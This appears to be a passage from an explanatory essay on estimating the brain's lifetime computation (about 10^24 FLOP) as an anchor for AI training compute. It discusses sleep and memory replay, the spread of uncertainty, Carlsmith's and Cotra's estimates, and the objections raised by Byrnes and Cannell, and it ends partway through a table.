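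Neurons also keep firing during sleep. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded from 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They studied "concept cells", neurons that respond to one particular person or object, whether the patient sees a picture or reads the name. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, 29 of these cells fired an average of 2.28 times a second when the patients were awake, 1.97 times in deep sleep and 1.81 times in REM sleep. The difference between waking and deep sleep was not statistically significant.

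Other parts of the brain follow different patterns. *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM* (Miyawaki, Watson and Diba, 2019) reports that when rats passed from non-REM into REM sleep, firing fell in the hippocampus and rose in the frontal cortex. *Global sleep homeostasis reflects temporally and spatially integrated local cortical neuronal activity* reports that cortical neurons fired more in waking than in non-REM sleep in every animal, with REM sleep usually in between. A single firing rate for the sleeping brain would therefore hide these differences, but no rate measured here is near zero. If energy use or firing is a reasonable guide to computation, the brain keeps up most of its waking rate of computation during sleep.

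### Replay

The best reason to include sleep in a training total is that some of the brain's activity during sleep repeats the day's experience. Much of the evidence comes from place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular location. As a rat runs through a maze, its place cells fire in a sequence that traces the route. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition* describes how researchers found that place cells which had fired together in the maze tended to do so again during later sleep. Researchers then found that the cells also fired in the same order. Neuroscientists call this replay, and in the hippocampus it often occurs during ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical activity.

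Replay is often much faster than the original experience. In rodents, it runs about 20 times faster in the hippocampus and 5 to 10 times faster in the cortex, according to *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay*. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*, a 2020 review, describes reports of compressed reactivation in people who were remembering or resting. *Targeted memory reactivation elicits temporally compressed reactivation linked to spindles* (2026) reports that patterns of human brain activity recurred 3 to 20 times faster in deep sleep than in waking.

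*Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep* (Rubin, Hosman and colleagues, 2022) gives unusually direct evidence of replay in one person, a 36-year-old man with paralysis who had two grids of 96 electrodes in his motor cortex. He steered a cursor by imagining movements of his right hand, and used it to play a memory game in which he had to visit four coloured targets in the right order. One order came up in 120 of the 160 rounds. That night the researchers ran the recordings of his sleeping brain through the same software that had moved the cursor. The path for the repeated sequence appeared more often than chance, mostly in deep sleep, at one to four times the original speed.

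Human replay does not always preserve the order of events. Niediek and colleagues taught their patients a short picture story in the evening, choosing pictures that would activate the concept cells they had found. During deep sleep, cells for concepts in the story fired together more often than comparable cells that had not responded to any of its pictures, especially during ripples. But the order in which pairs of cells fired did not match the story. In the hippocampus, 11 of the 28 pairs they could test fired in story order, about as many as expected by chance.

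These recordings do not show that replay causes learning. Disrupting replay is a better test. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes an experiment in which rats learned where to find food in an eight-arm maze. While they slept, a device detected ripples and interrupted each one with an electrical pulse. These rats learned more slowly and performed consistently worse than control rats that received the same pulses outside ripples. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* reports a similar experiment in 2026, in which disrupting ripples during sleep and rest interfered with fast learning in four rats.

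Replay also occurs outside the hippocampus. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, trained mice to poke their noses into five holes in a fixed order. The skill depended on the striatum, a region deep in the brain, where the researchers recorded replay in eight mice. Most replays lasted 100 to 400 milliseconds, and their speeds ranged from a fifth of the waking speed or less to 20 times the waking speed. Replay continued after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus on both sides.

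In a separate test, Thompson and colleagues infused a drug that blocks many synaptic changes into the striatum right after training, before the mice returned to their cages to sleep. Early in training, the treated mice performed significantly worse the next day, falling back on average to the level they had reached a day before the infusion. This shows that something after training matters, but it does not prove that replay is responsible, because the drug affected all plasticity in the area.

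Ripples in waking animals may be less important. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024) disrupted these ripples in rats and found no effect on the animals' ability to memorise places. A waking brain also does not simply make up for lost sleep. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* (Giri, Kaya and colleagues, 2023) found that rats kept awake after exploring a new maze had ripples at least as often as sleeping rats did, but less replay.

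Replay is a reason to count the sleeping brain's operations, but its high speed is not a reason to multiply them by 20. Suppose a rat takes four seconds to run along a track and its brain replays the run in 0.2 seconds. If each place cell fires as many spikes as it did on the track, the replay takes about as many operations as the run, in a twentieth of the time. The average firing rate in sleep already includes those spikes, and it is usually at or below the waking rate.

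### Strengthening and weakening synapses

Many researchers think replay helps memory by strengthening synapses. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* notes that neurons taking part in a replay fire within tens of milliseconds of one another, close enough to change the strength of their connections.

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed instead that sleep mainly weakens synapses. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, a day of learning makes synapses stronger overall, and sleep restores the balance. This would limit the brain's energy use and leave room for further learning.

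If stronger synapses use more energy, the brain's energy use should rise during waking and fall after sleep. Vyazovskiy (2008) found results consistent with this in mice. The slow waves of deep sleep also fit the hypothesis. They are largest after a long time awake and shrink as sleep continues, according to *The Interaction Between Sleep and Metabolism in Alzheimer’s Disease*.

Much of the other evidence comes from firing rates. Miyawaki and colleagues found that rates fell overall during sleep in the hippocampus and frontal cortex of rats. *Firing Activities of REM- and NREM-Preferring Neurons Are Differently Modulated* reports gradual declines in three brain regions, although a given neuron's firing rate was only weakly related to how long the animal had been asleep.

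Findings from the visual cortex fit less well. *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate* reports that firing in the visual cortex of mice changed little during non-REM sleep and rose during REM sleep. In mice that had just seen a new visual pattern, the rise was mostly in neurons that had been firing slowly. Firing rates are also an indirect measure of synaptic strength, because brain chemistry changes between waking and sleep and affects how easily neurons fire.

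Both accounts could be right, since sleep might weaken most synapses while replay strengthens or protects a few. Existing experiments do not clearly separate the two. Miyawaki and colleagues link the weakening of synapses in the hippocampus to ripples, the same events that often carry replay. A rat that learns poorly after losing its ripples may therefore have missed the replay, the weakening or both. The drug that Thompson and colleagues used has the same problem, because it blocks receptors involved in both weakening and strengthening synapses.

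The two processes could require very different amounts of computation on a computer. Multiplying 10^15 synaptic weights by a number slightly below one, once a night for 32 years, takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Running the whole brain model through every second of sleep takes 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 30,000 times as much. If sleep helped learning only by weakening every synapse by the same proportion, a program could get the same benefit with very little computation. But the brain may need a night of activity to determine which synapses to weaken and by how much. Replay would take more computation because it means running parts of the network again.

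### Totals under three rules

The simplest rule excludes sleep, on the grounds that a person gathers experience only while awake. Another counts every second in full, as Cotra does. A third gives each second of sleep a weight based on the brain's energy use.

The weight can come from the measurements above. Suppose non-REM sleep takes up 77.5% of the night and uses 23% less energy than waking, as Buchsbaum and colleagues found, and REM sleep uses the same amount as waking:

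0.775 × 0.77 + 0.225 × 1.00 = 0.82

Each second of sleep then counts as 0.82 waking seconds, so the 3.84 × 10^8 seconds of sleep add 3.15 × 10^8 to the waking total.

| Rule | Seconds counted | FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude from 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude sleep | 6.3 × 10^8 | 6.3 × 10^23 | −0.20 |
| Weight sleep by energy use | 9.4 × 10^8 | 9.4 × 10^23 | −0.03 |
| Count sleep in full | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.00 |

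The energy-weighted total changes little with the experiment used to set the weight. *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness*, a review, reports that glucose use falls by 12% to 44% during non-REM sleep. Those extremes give totals of 9.7 × 10^23 and 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Glucose use implies higher rates of computation in childhood, which raise all three totals, but excluding sleep still removes about 38%.

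Energy use is a less certain guide to computation at night than during the day. *Ketones and Sleep*, a 2026 review, describes non-REM sleep as a time when the brain shifts energy towards upkeep, such as replacing proteins and restocking its fuel reserves. Energy use would then overstate the sleeping brain's computation. But if the true weight for sleep were only 0.5, the total would fall by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

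The table also treats 10^15 FLOP/s as the speed of a waking brain. Carlsmith's estimate does not distinguish waking from sleep, and the figure might be better understood as an average over both. In that case the waking rate would be about 7% higher, and the total without sleep would be 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^23.

### Data received and computation done

Whether to count sleep depends on what the total will be compared with. An estimate of how much data a human learns from should count only waking seconds, because a sleeping person takes in very little from the outside world and replay only reuses what the person has already experienced. Including sleep would overstate the data by about 60%.

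Going over old data adds computation but no new data. Training a network twice on the same text, for example, uses twice as many FLOP as training on it once. The training compute of an AI model includes every pass over the data, so a comparable figure for the brain should include the operations it performs during replay. Nobody can yet separate those operations from the rest of the brain's activity during sleep, so counting all seconds, asleep or awake, is the better default for computation. Weighting them by energy use is a small refinement.

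A developer who wanted the smallest sufficient estimate of compute might still prefer the waking total. That would be reasonable if a program could learn as well as a person without repeating its experience, or if the useful part of sleep took as little computation as scaling down a list of weights. The experiments on rats and mice suggest that animals need something that happens after training, but they do not show how many operations it takes.

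## The spread around 10^24 FLOP

Nearly all of the spread around 10^24 FLOP comes from uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs per second. The lifetime figure is this rate multiplied by the number of seconds counted, so an error in either changes the total by the same proportion. Estimates of the rate differ by several orders of magnitude, while most reasonable choices about the age cutoff and sleep change the total by less than a factor of two.

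### Adding errors in orders of magnitude

Suppose the assumed brain rate is ten times too low and the number of seconds is two times too low. The total is then 20 times too low. Multiplying 10 by 2 is the same as adding their logarithms, 1 and 0.3, which gives 1.3 orders of magnitude. In the same way:

log(total FLOP) = log(brain rate) + log(seconds)

Errors can also partly cancel. If the rate were ten times too low and the number of seconds two times too high, the total would be five times too low. Adding the two uncertainties in full gives the worst case, where both errors are in the same direction.

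The usual method is to combine standard deviations, which measure how far a quantity typically falls from its average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre, and 90% lie within 1.645. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. When the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add:

variance of total = variance of brain rate + variance of age cutoff + variance of sleep

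Factors are independent if knowing one doesn't help to estimate the others. The factors here are nearly independent, since a better count of synapses, for example, would not help to estimate the age at which people do their best work. If the errors in two factors were correlated, the formula would need an extra term, which would widen the spread if the errors tended to go in the same direction and narrow it if they tended to go in opposite directions.

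Because the standard deviations are squared before they are added, the largest one mostly determines the combined uncertainty. For example, standard deviations of 1 and 0.3 combine to √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04, barely more than the larger one alone.

### A worked example

The spreads in this example are illustrative and do not come from data. Each factor has a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped when plotted in orders of magnitude. The brain rate has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude. The age cutoff has a standard deviation of 0.15, which puts 90% of the probability between ages 18 and 56. Sleep has a standard deviation of 0.1, so leaving it out altogether is about two standard deviations from the central value.

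| Factor | Central value | Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain rate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 97% |
| Age cutoff | 32 years | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 2% |
| Sleep | Every second counted | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 1% |
| Total | 10^24 FLOP | 1.02 | 1.0325 | 100% |

The standard deviation of the total is √1.0325, or 1.02 orders of magnitude. The 90% range extends 1.645 × 1.02 = 1.67 orders of magnitude on either side of 10^24, from about 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

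The top of that range is about 2,200 times the bottom. Knowing exactly which age cutoff to use and how to treat sleep would reduce the ratio only to about 1,950. Halving the standard deviation of the estimate of the brain's computation rate would reduce it to 56.

Other reasonable assumptions about time make little difference. Adding a standard deviation of 0.1 for the changing rate of a child's brain leaves the total standard deviation at 1.02. Even if all three errors in the table always went in the same direction, it would be only 1.25. A bell curve is the wrong shape for sleep, because leaving out seconds spent asleep can only lower the estimate of total computation, but the effect is too small to matter.

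Cotra multiplied a distribution of brain computation rates by a fixed billion seconds. The example suggests this simplification made little difference. Cotra's training multiplier adds far more uncertainty than any choice about age or sleep, and in a 2021 interview Cotra said the full estimate of training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

A standard deviation of 1 for the brain rate is much narrower than Carlsmith's own view. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives probabilities for the smallest number of FLOP/s that could run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Multiplying by a billion seconds turns them into probabilities for the lifetime figure:

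| Brain rate, FLOP/s | Lifetime figure, FLOP | Carlsmith's probability | Probability in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | Below 10^22 | 15% | 2.5% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^22 to 10^24 | 30% | 47.5% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 30% | 47.5% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 10^26 to 10^30 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Above 10^21 | Above 10^30 | 5% | Almost zero |

The worked example puts 95% of the probability between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, compared with only 60% under Carlsmith's numbers. If the probability within each of his ranges is spread evenly across the orders of magnitude, the middle 70% runs from 10^22 to 10^28 FLOP, compared with about 9 × 10^22 to 10^25 in the worked example.

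Carlsmith sets no lower limit for the bottom range and no upper limit for the top one, so calculating a standard deviation requires assuming both. If each range extends another two orders of magnitude, the standard deviation of the brain rate is about 2.8 orders of magnitude. Adding the same uncertainties for age and sleep as before hardly changes this, because the brain rate accounts for more than 99% of the variance. The 90% range for the lifetime figure is then about 5 × 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP.

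A rate above 10^17 FLOP/s is more likely (25%) than one below 10^13 (15%). For the rate to be below 10^13, either fewer spikes would have to arrive at synapses than Carlsmith estimates, or each would have to take less than one FLOP on average to model. Computing whether a neuron fires would also have to take fewer than 100 FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith thinks many experts, even among those who favour simple models, would find this too low.

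The range from 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s corresponds to the most common method in the literature, which allows one operation for each spike at a synapse. This leaves limited room for anything else, because updating even a very basic model of every neuron once a millisecond takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, half the range's maximum. The next range, up to 10^17 FLOP/s, has room for more elaborate learning rules and more detailed neuron models.

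Carlsmith sees little positive evidence for rates above 10^17. He gives a 20% probability to the range from 10^17 to 10^21, in part because the range is wide and he may have made a mistake he hasn't noticed. That averages 5% per order of magnitude, compared with 15% per order of magnitude between 10^13 and 10^17. He gives another 5% to rates above 10^21 because the arguments against them from the brain's energy supply, and the experts who support those arguments, could be wrong.

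With such a long upper tail, the median is a better central estimate than the average, because a small chance of an enormous number barely moves the median. A 5% chance of more than 10^30 FLOP makes the average at least 5 × 10^28, although Carlsmith's median brain rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s gives a lifetime figure of only 10^24. Even in the worked example, the average is about 15 times the median.

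### Judgement, experts and definitions

Carlsmith's percentages are degrees of belief, not frequencies. He calls them rough, and they were still changing in the final stages of his project as he found new evidence. Someone else could read the same studies and reasonably give 10% or 40% to a range where he gives 20%.

Carlsmith's interviews can't be treated as a poll of neuroscientists. He chose people partly for their expertise and willingness to talk, and partly because other interviewees recommended them. He thinks this selection may have favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers. If so, a representative group might put more probability above 10^17 FLOP/s. He suggests collecting expert opinion in a more standardised way, which would show how widely experts disagree but not which of them is right.

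His probabilities apply only to models that represent every neuron and synapse, so they exclude programs that summarise whole groups of neurons. He thinks it very plausible that the brain's tasks can be done without representing every neuron. Someone estimating the fewest FLOP/s that would suffice should therefore put more than 15% probability below 10^13.

Some of the disagreement is about what the number is supposed to mean, which measurement can't resolve. Carlsmith finds no single answer even for the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The number of FLOP/s needed to play the video game *Donkey Kong* the way the chip does depends on how much of the circuitry a program has to copy.

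The same choice arises for the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, the Google DeepMind researcher distinguishes a model that performs the brain's tasks from one that captures everything the brain does. The second would have to include homeostasis, the processes that keep conditions in the body stable. The two models could require very different FLOP/s even if neuroscientists agreed on every fact about neurons.

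Treating a choice between definitions as ordinary error can produce an estimate that is wrong under all of them. Suppose one definition gives exactly 10^13 FLOP/s and another gives exactly 10^17. Their geometric mean is 10^15, which is off by a factor of 100 under either definition. Publishing a separate figure for each would be more informative than widening the error bars around the mean.

### Why published ranges differ

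*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a 2023 post that condenses Cotra's argument, gives 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP for the computation a brain performs while growing up. It multiplies a brain rate of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which it attributes to Carlsmith, by 10^9 seconds. Carlsmith's main range is wider, at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and his appendix implies a probability of only about 30% for the narrower range.

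The post's ranges are scenarios, deliberately given without probabilities, so 10^23 to 10^25 is not a 90% range. The post also considers algorithms 100 times more efficient and 100 times less efficient than the brain, which would widen the range to 10^21 to 10^27. The added width reflects uncertainty about how well AI developers use computation, not about the brain itself.

The table converts this and other estimates to lifetime figures using a billion seconds.

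| Source | Brain rate, FLOP/s | Lifetime figure, FLOP | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* | At most 10^14 | At most 10^23 | Fewer synapses, and one FLOP per spike |
| *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* | 10^14 to 10^16 | 10^23 to 10^25 | Narrower version of Carlsmith's range |
| Carlsmith, main range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 | 1 to 100 FLOP per spike |
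| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^15 to 10^17 | 10^24 to 10^26 | More computation in dendrites and glia |
| The 2025 paper on neuromorphic computing | 9 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 | Neurons firing 1,000 to 2,000 times a second |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 10^29 to 10^30 | More complex neurons that compute between spikes |

All the differences in the table come from the brain rate.

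Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute about three of their extra orders of magnitude to the complexity of real neurons. About two more come from their argument that Carlsmith overlooked the computation a neuron does to determine whether to fire, even when it stays silent. But Carlsmith's estimates for firing already include some of that computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give his range as 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which makes their figure look closer to his than it is, but his appendix implies a probability of only about 10% for anything above 10^20 FLOP/s.

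The same authors reach a much higher number, 8 × 10^34 FLOP, by a different method. They start with an estimate by the chip company Cerebras for training a language model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. They multiply it by 1,000 for the complexity of neurons, by 10,000 for the amount of data a person takes in, and by ten to remove a saving that Cerebras had assumed. This is an estimate for a training run on computer chips, so it is not a suitable upper end for a range of the brain's own computation.

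Some people derive a different brain rate from AI systems. A commenter on the 2023 post thought the abilities of the GPT models suggested about 10^13 FLOP/s for human-level AI, which would give a lifetime figure of 10^22 FLOP. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes even more extreme disagreement, between AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human-level AI needs very little computing power and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that was orders of magnitude above the post's own figure. These estimates depend on how efficient AI software can become as well as on what brains do.

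### The measurement that would narrow the range most

The same rule can show which part of the brain rate contributes most of the uncertainty. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike per second and by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of these is a 90% range and that the three factors are independent:

| Factor | Width of range, orders of magnitude | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
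|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 1 | 0.30 | 17% |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 1 | 0.30 | 17% |
| FLOP per spike | 2 | 0.61 | 67% |

The combined standard deviation is 0.74, which gives a 90% range of about 6 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This is narrower than 10^13 to 10^17 because the three factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest values. It is close to the range in the 2023 post, so that range would be reasonable for someone confident that Carlsmith's method includes everything important. Carlsmith isn't that confident, and his appendix allows for processes and mistakes that the three factors don't cover.

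In this example, perfectly measuring either the number of synapses or the average firing rate would remove only a sixth of the variance. The FLOP per spike accounts for two thirds, so it would be most useful to measure how far a model of a neuron and its synapses, including how they learn, can be simplified without losing the brain's performance.

A more detailed picture of the brain's structure would not provide that by itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes scanning a brain from working out how its parts function, and points out that a perfect scan is useless without a model that can run it. Tests on single neurons would help more. Carlsmith suggests measuring how large an artificial network must be to predict a neuron's behaviour at different levels of accuracy. But these tests would not show how much accuracy the brain needs.

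His most ambitious suggestion for addressing this is to start, like Zanichelli and colleagues, by simulating a simple animal such as *C. elegans*. Researchers would then simplify the simulation until it no longer reproduced the animal's behaviour. The simplest version that still worked would give a sufficient number of FLOP for each neuron and each spike. Those numbers might not apply to people, because human neurons may do more than a worm's.

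Such an experiment could be most useful for ruling out the high estimates, because a working simulation proves that its level of detail is enough. If researchers showed this way that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough for a human brain, they could rule out Carlsmith's top two ranges. With the same assumption about the bottom range as before, the standard deviation of the brain rate would fall from 2.8 to 1.6 orders of magnitude.

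## From brain computation to a training requirement for AI

To estimate AI training compute from the brain's computation, a forecaster has to decide how much more or less computation a developer would need than a growing child. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a training multiplier with a median of about 1,000. The multiplier is a probability distribution so wide that it affects the estimate more than any discovery about the brain's speed could.

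### Choosing the multiplier

After multiplying a distribution for the brain rate by a billion seconds, Cotra multiplied the result by a log-normal distribution with a median of three orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of about five. At the medians:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s × 1,000 = 10^27 FLOP

Cotra also skewed the distribution to the right, giving it a longer tail of high values. The median implies a 50% chance that researchers using 2020 methods could train a transformative model with at most 1,000 times the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The standard deviation is five orders of magnitude. In an ordinary bell curve with the same median and spread, the multiplier would have about a 27% chance of being below 1 and about a 16% chance of being above 100 million.

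Cotra gave four reasons for expecting AI training to need more computation than a brain. One reason is that AI models need much more data than people do. Cotra measured models' experience in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person would in one second, which for text is about three or four words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 100 billion subjective seconds, or 100 human lifetimes of 32 years. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game *Dota 2*, trained on 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar on 10,000. None of these models was transformative, and Cotra doubted that a transformative one would need much less data.

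These ratios do not translate directly into ratios of computation. GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of experience, but its training took only a third as much computation as the lifetime figure, because it used about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each subjective second, roughly 300 times less than the brain rate. A model trained on more data than a person receives needs more computation than a brain only if the model is also fairly large.

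Elsewhere in the forecast, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about ten times as many operations per subjective second as the brain. Cotra argues that a larger model usually has more parameters, and that setting more parameters takes more data. Making a model ten times larger therefore raises its training compute about a hundredfold, because it needs about ten times as much compute per subjective second and about ten times as many subjective seconds of training.

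Another reason comes from Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human artefacts with their natural counterparts. He found that artefacts typically take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra saw a lifetime of learning as more like manufacturing the brain than running it, so the larger penalty seemed more appropriate.

Finally, evolution may give babies a head start. They may be born with some grasp of what faces look like, how languages are structured, or how one object is separate from another. Programmers might be able to give a model the same head start, but they might need trial and error to find out how. Otherwise, the model might need extra training to catch up.

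These four reasons don't determine a particular number. The data comparison gives factors of 100 to 10,000, but these are ratios of experience, not FLOP. The argument about size gives about 100, the one about manufacturing gives 1,000 to 100,000, and Cotra put no figure on the head start. The first two also overlap, since both depend on how much data large models need. Cotra chose 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", and someone who accepted all four reasons could just as well have chosen 100 or 10,000.

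### Discounting what developers could already afford

A distribution this wide gives some probability to very small training runs. In 2020 Cotra thought these could be largely ruled out. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, and many companies could have spent far more. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation had been enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already, or at least trained models with a massive economic impact.

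Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and left everything above 10^27 unchanged. Between those two points, the discount shrinks steadily with each order of magnitude:

| Training requirement, FLOP | Share of its probability that remains |
|---|---|
| 10^23 or less | 0% |
| 10^24 | 25% |
| 10^25 | 50% |
| 10^26 | 75% |
| 10^27 or more | 100% |

This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor's distribution, and Cotra scaled up the rest to total 100%. The same rule removed about 10% from the forecast's brain-sized network that needed the least training compute, and less than 5% from each of the other anchors.

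The cut applies only to the methods of 2020. Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the requirement in later years, possibly to less than 10^23 FLOP. Nobody had trained a transformative model with little compute by 2020, but this is much weaker evidence about methods not yet invented than about the methods people were using.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, partly because even 10^27 FLOP seemed too little to train a brain-sized network. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that is enough for 10^11 subjective seconds of training. A model with 10^15 parameters would therefore train on one subjective second of experience per 10,000 parameters, whereas GPT-3 trained on almost two tokens per parameter.

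Researchers might avoid this problem by finding a way to train a very large model on far less data than past trends suggest, which Cotra thought unlikely within a few years. Alternatively, a much smaller model might be enough, using only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and learning from examples lasting 1 to 10 seconds. Cotra thought this unlikely too, because such a model would have to be far more efficient than the brain. But it was closer to what developers were already building, since GPT-3 used about 10^12 FLOP to produce three tokens, or roughly one subjective second of text.

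### Why summaries give 10^24, 10^27 or 10^28

Writers quote three different numbers for the lifetime anchor, each from a different stage of the calculation:

| Figure, FLOP | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | Computation by one brain from birth to 32 |
| 10^27 | The same total after the median multiplier of 1,000 |
| 10^28 | The median training requirement in Cotra's distribution, according to Epoch AI's guide |

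Epoch AI's guide introduces 10^27 as the result of plugging in the brain's FLOP/s, so it is easy to mistake for the brain's own computation. The guide does not explain the step from 10^27 to 10^28, but the discount for affordable runs probably accounts for it. The discount removes 30 percentage points of probability, all from below 10^27. If half the probability was below 10^27 before the discount, 20 points remain below and 50 above. About 71% of the remaining probability is then above 10^27, so the median rises.

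How far the median rises depends on the shape of the curve. With an ordinary bell curve, the same rule would remove about 35% of the probability and move the median to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The 10^28 FLOP figure is therefore best treated as accurate to within about an order of magnitude.

Unlike the brain total, the compute needed to train transformative AI falls as algorithms improve, so an estimate of it needs a date. Cotra's 10^27 FLOP assumes the methods of 2020. Astral Codex Ten, which traces the forecast's main error to algorithmic progress, uses a rate at which algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 730 in six years, to roughly 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, which is close to the lifetime figure. This assumes that progress on existing models carries over fully to a transformative one, which nobody has been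 able to test.

### How much the multiplier adds to the uncertainty

The brain total already has a wide spread. Carlsmith's probabilities imply a standard deviation of about 2.8 orders of magnitude for the brain rate, under the assumptions used earlier for the ends of his range. If the multiplier is independent of the brain rate, and we ignore its skew and the discount for affordable runs, the two combine to:

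√(5² + 2.8²) = 5.7 orders of magnitude

The multiplier accounts for about 76% of the variance. If neuroscientists measured the brain rate exactly, the standard deviation would fall only from 5.7 to 5 orders of magnitude. If the brain rate's spread is instead 1 order of magnitude, as in the earlier worked example, the multiplier accounts for about 96% of the variance, and an exact measurement would barely reduce the standard deviation.

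Cotra based the spread of five orders of magnitude on beliefs about algorithmic progress, so better evidence about how quickly AI methods improve would narrow the estimate more than better evidence about synapses. Brain research could still help indirectly if it showed how people learn so much from so little data, since AI developers might be able to copy the method.

### Byrnes's case for the lifetime comparison

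Steven Byrnes thinks Cotra gave the lifetime anchor too little weight, at least for one possible route to transformative AI. In this scenario, human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people could understand and that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and researchers eventually discover it. Training a model would then mean running that algorithm on a lifetime's worth of experience.

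On this view, a training run should be compared to a child's learning, not to evolution. In Byrnes's analogy, the genome is the source code, evolution is the researchers who write it, and a child's learning is what happens when the code runs. A developer who already had the algorithm would not need to repeat the search that produced it.

Byrnes then argues that most of Cotra's reasons for a large multiplier no longer apply. GPT-3's need for large amounts of data does not matter, because a program that learned as the brain does would need about as much data as a person. The lack of a transformative model in 2020 does not matter either, since no company could have used an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

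Byrnes also objects that the comparison with manufacturing counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already the speed a computer would need to do the brain's work. He uses electricity as an example. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s would use 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a brain. It would make no sense to multiply that by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, because human technology is generally less efficient than nature.

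Byrnes's best guess for the multiplier is well below 1 after engineers have spent a few years improving the program. As in his estimate of the brain rate, he expects programmers to avoid simulating neurons. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a loop of 30 neurons that generates a rhythm. Even without such savings, 10^24 FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that training would cost less than that.

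A training run that needs little compute could still be slow if the program had to learn everything in sequence, as a child does. Byrnes calculated that developers with AlphaStar's hardware could fit 10^24 FLOP into 140 days, but only if the learning could be divided among many chips. The program would then have to process about 80 seconds of experience every second. The total in FLOP does not show whether ten copies of a model could each learn something different for an hour and then combine what they had learned.

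The argument is reasonable if its assumptions hold, but its conclusion depends mostly on them. Byrnes presents it as an "if, then" argument and says he does not fully believe the assumptions himself. According to Astral Codex Ten, as of 2026 the field had not shifted away from the existing approach, and AI had improved mainly through more computation and more efficient use of it. Cotra's evidence about data is still relevant to models trained that way.

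The double-counting objection also holds only if the AI uses the brain's algorithm. Carlsmith's estimate covers the computation needed to run a program that does what the brain does, including its learning, but not the extra computation needed to train a different kind of program that learns less from each example. Byrnes's argument also doesn't account for the innate knowledge that evolution gives a newborn. A developer with the right learning algorithm but without that knowledge might need more than one lifetime of training to reach the same point.

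The two estimates are closer than they look, because Cotra's distribution includes multipliers well below 1 before the discount for affordable runs. Byrnes's argument is a good reason to consider such a multiplier possible with future methods, but a weaker reason to expect one from current methods.

### Cannell's rule for brains and networks

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on discussion forums, went further in 2022 and proposed a single rule for both. He argued that the ability of an efficient, flexible learning system is roughly proportional to all the computation it has used in learning, which he calculates as operations per step multiplied by the number of steps. He estimated this total for 17 brains, parts of brains and artificial networks. They include:

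| System | Total operations, by Cannell's estimate |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
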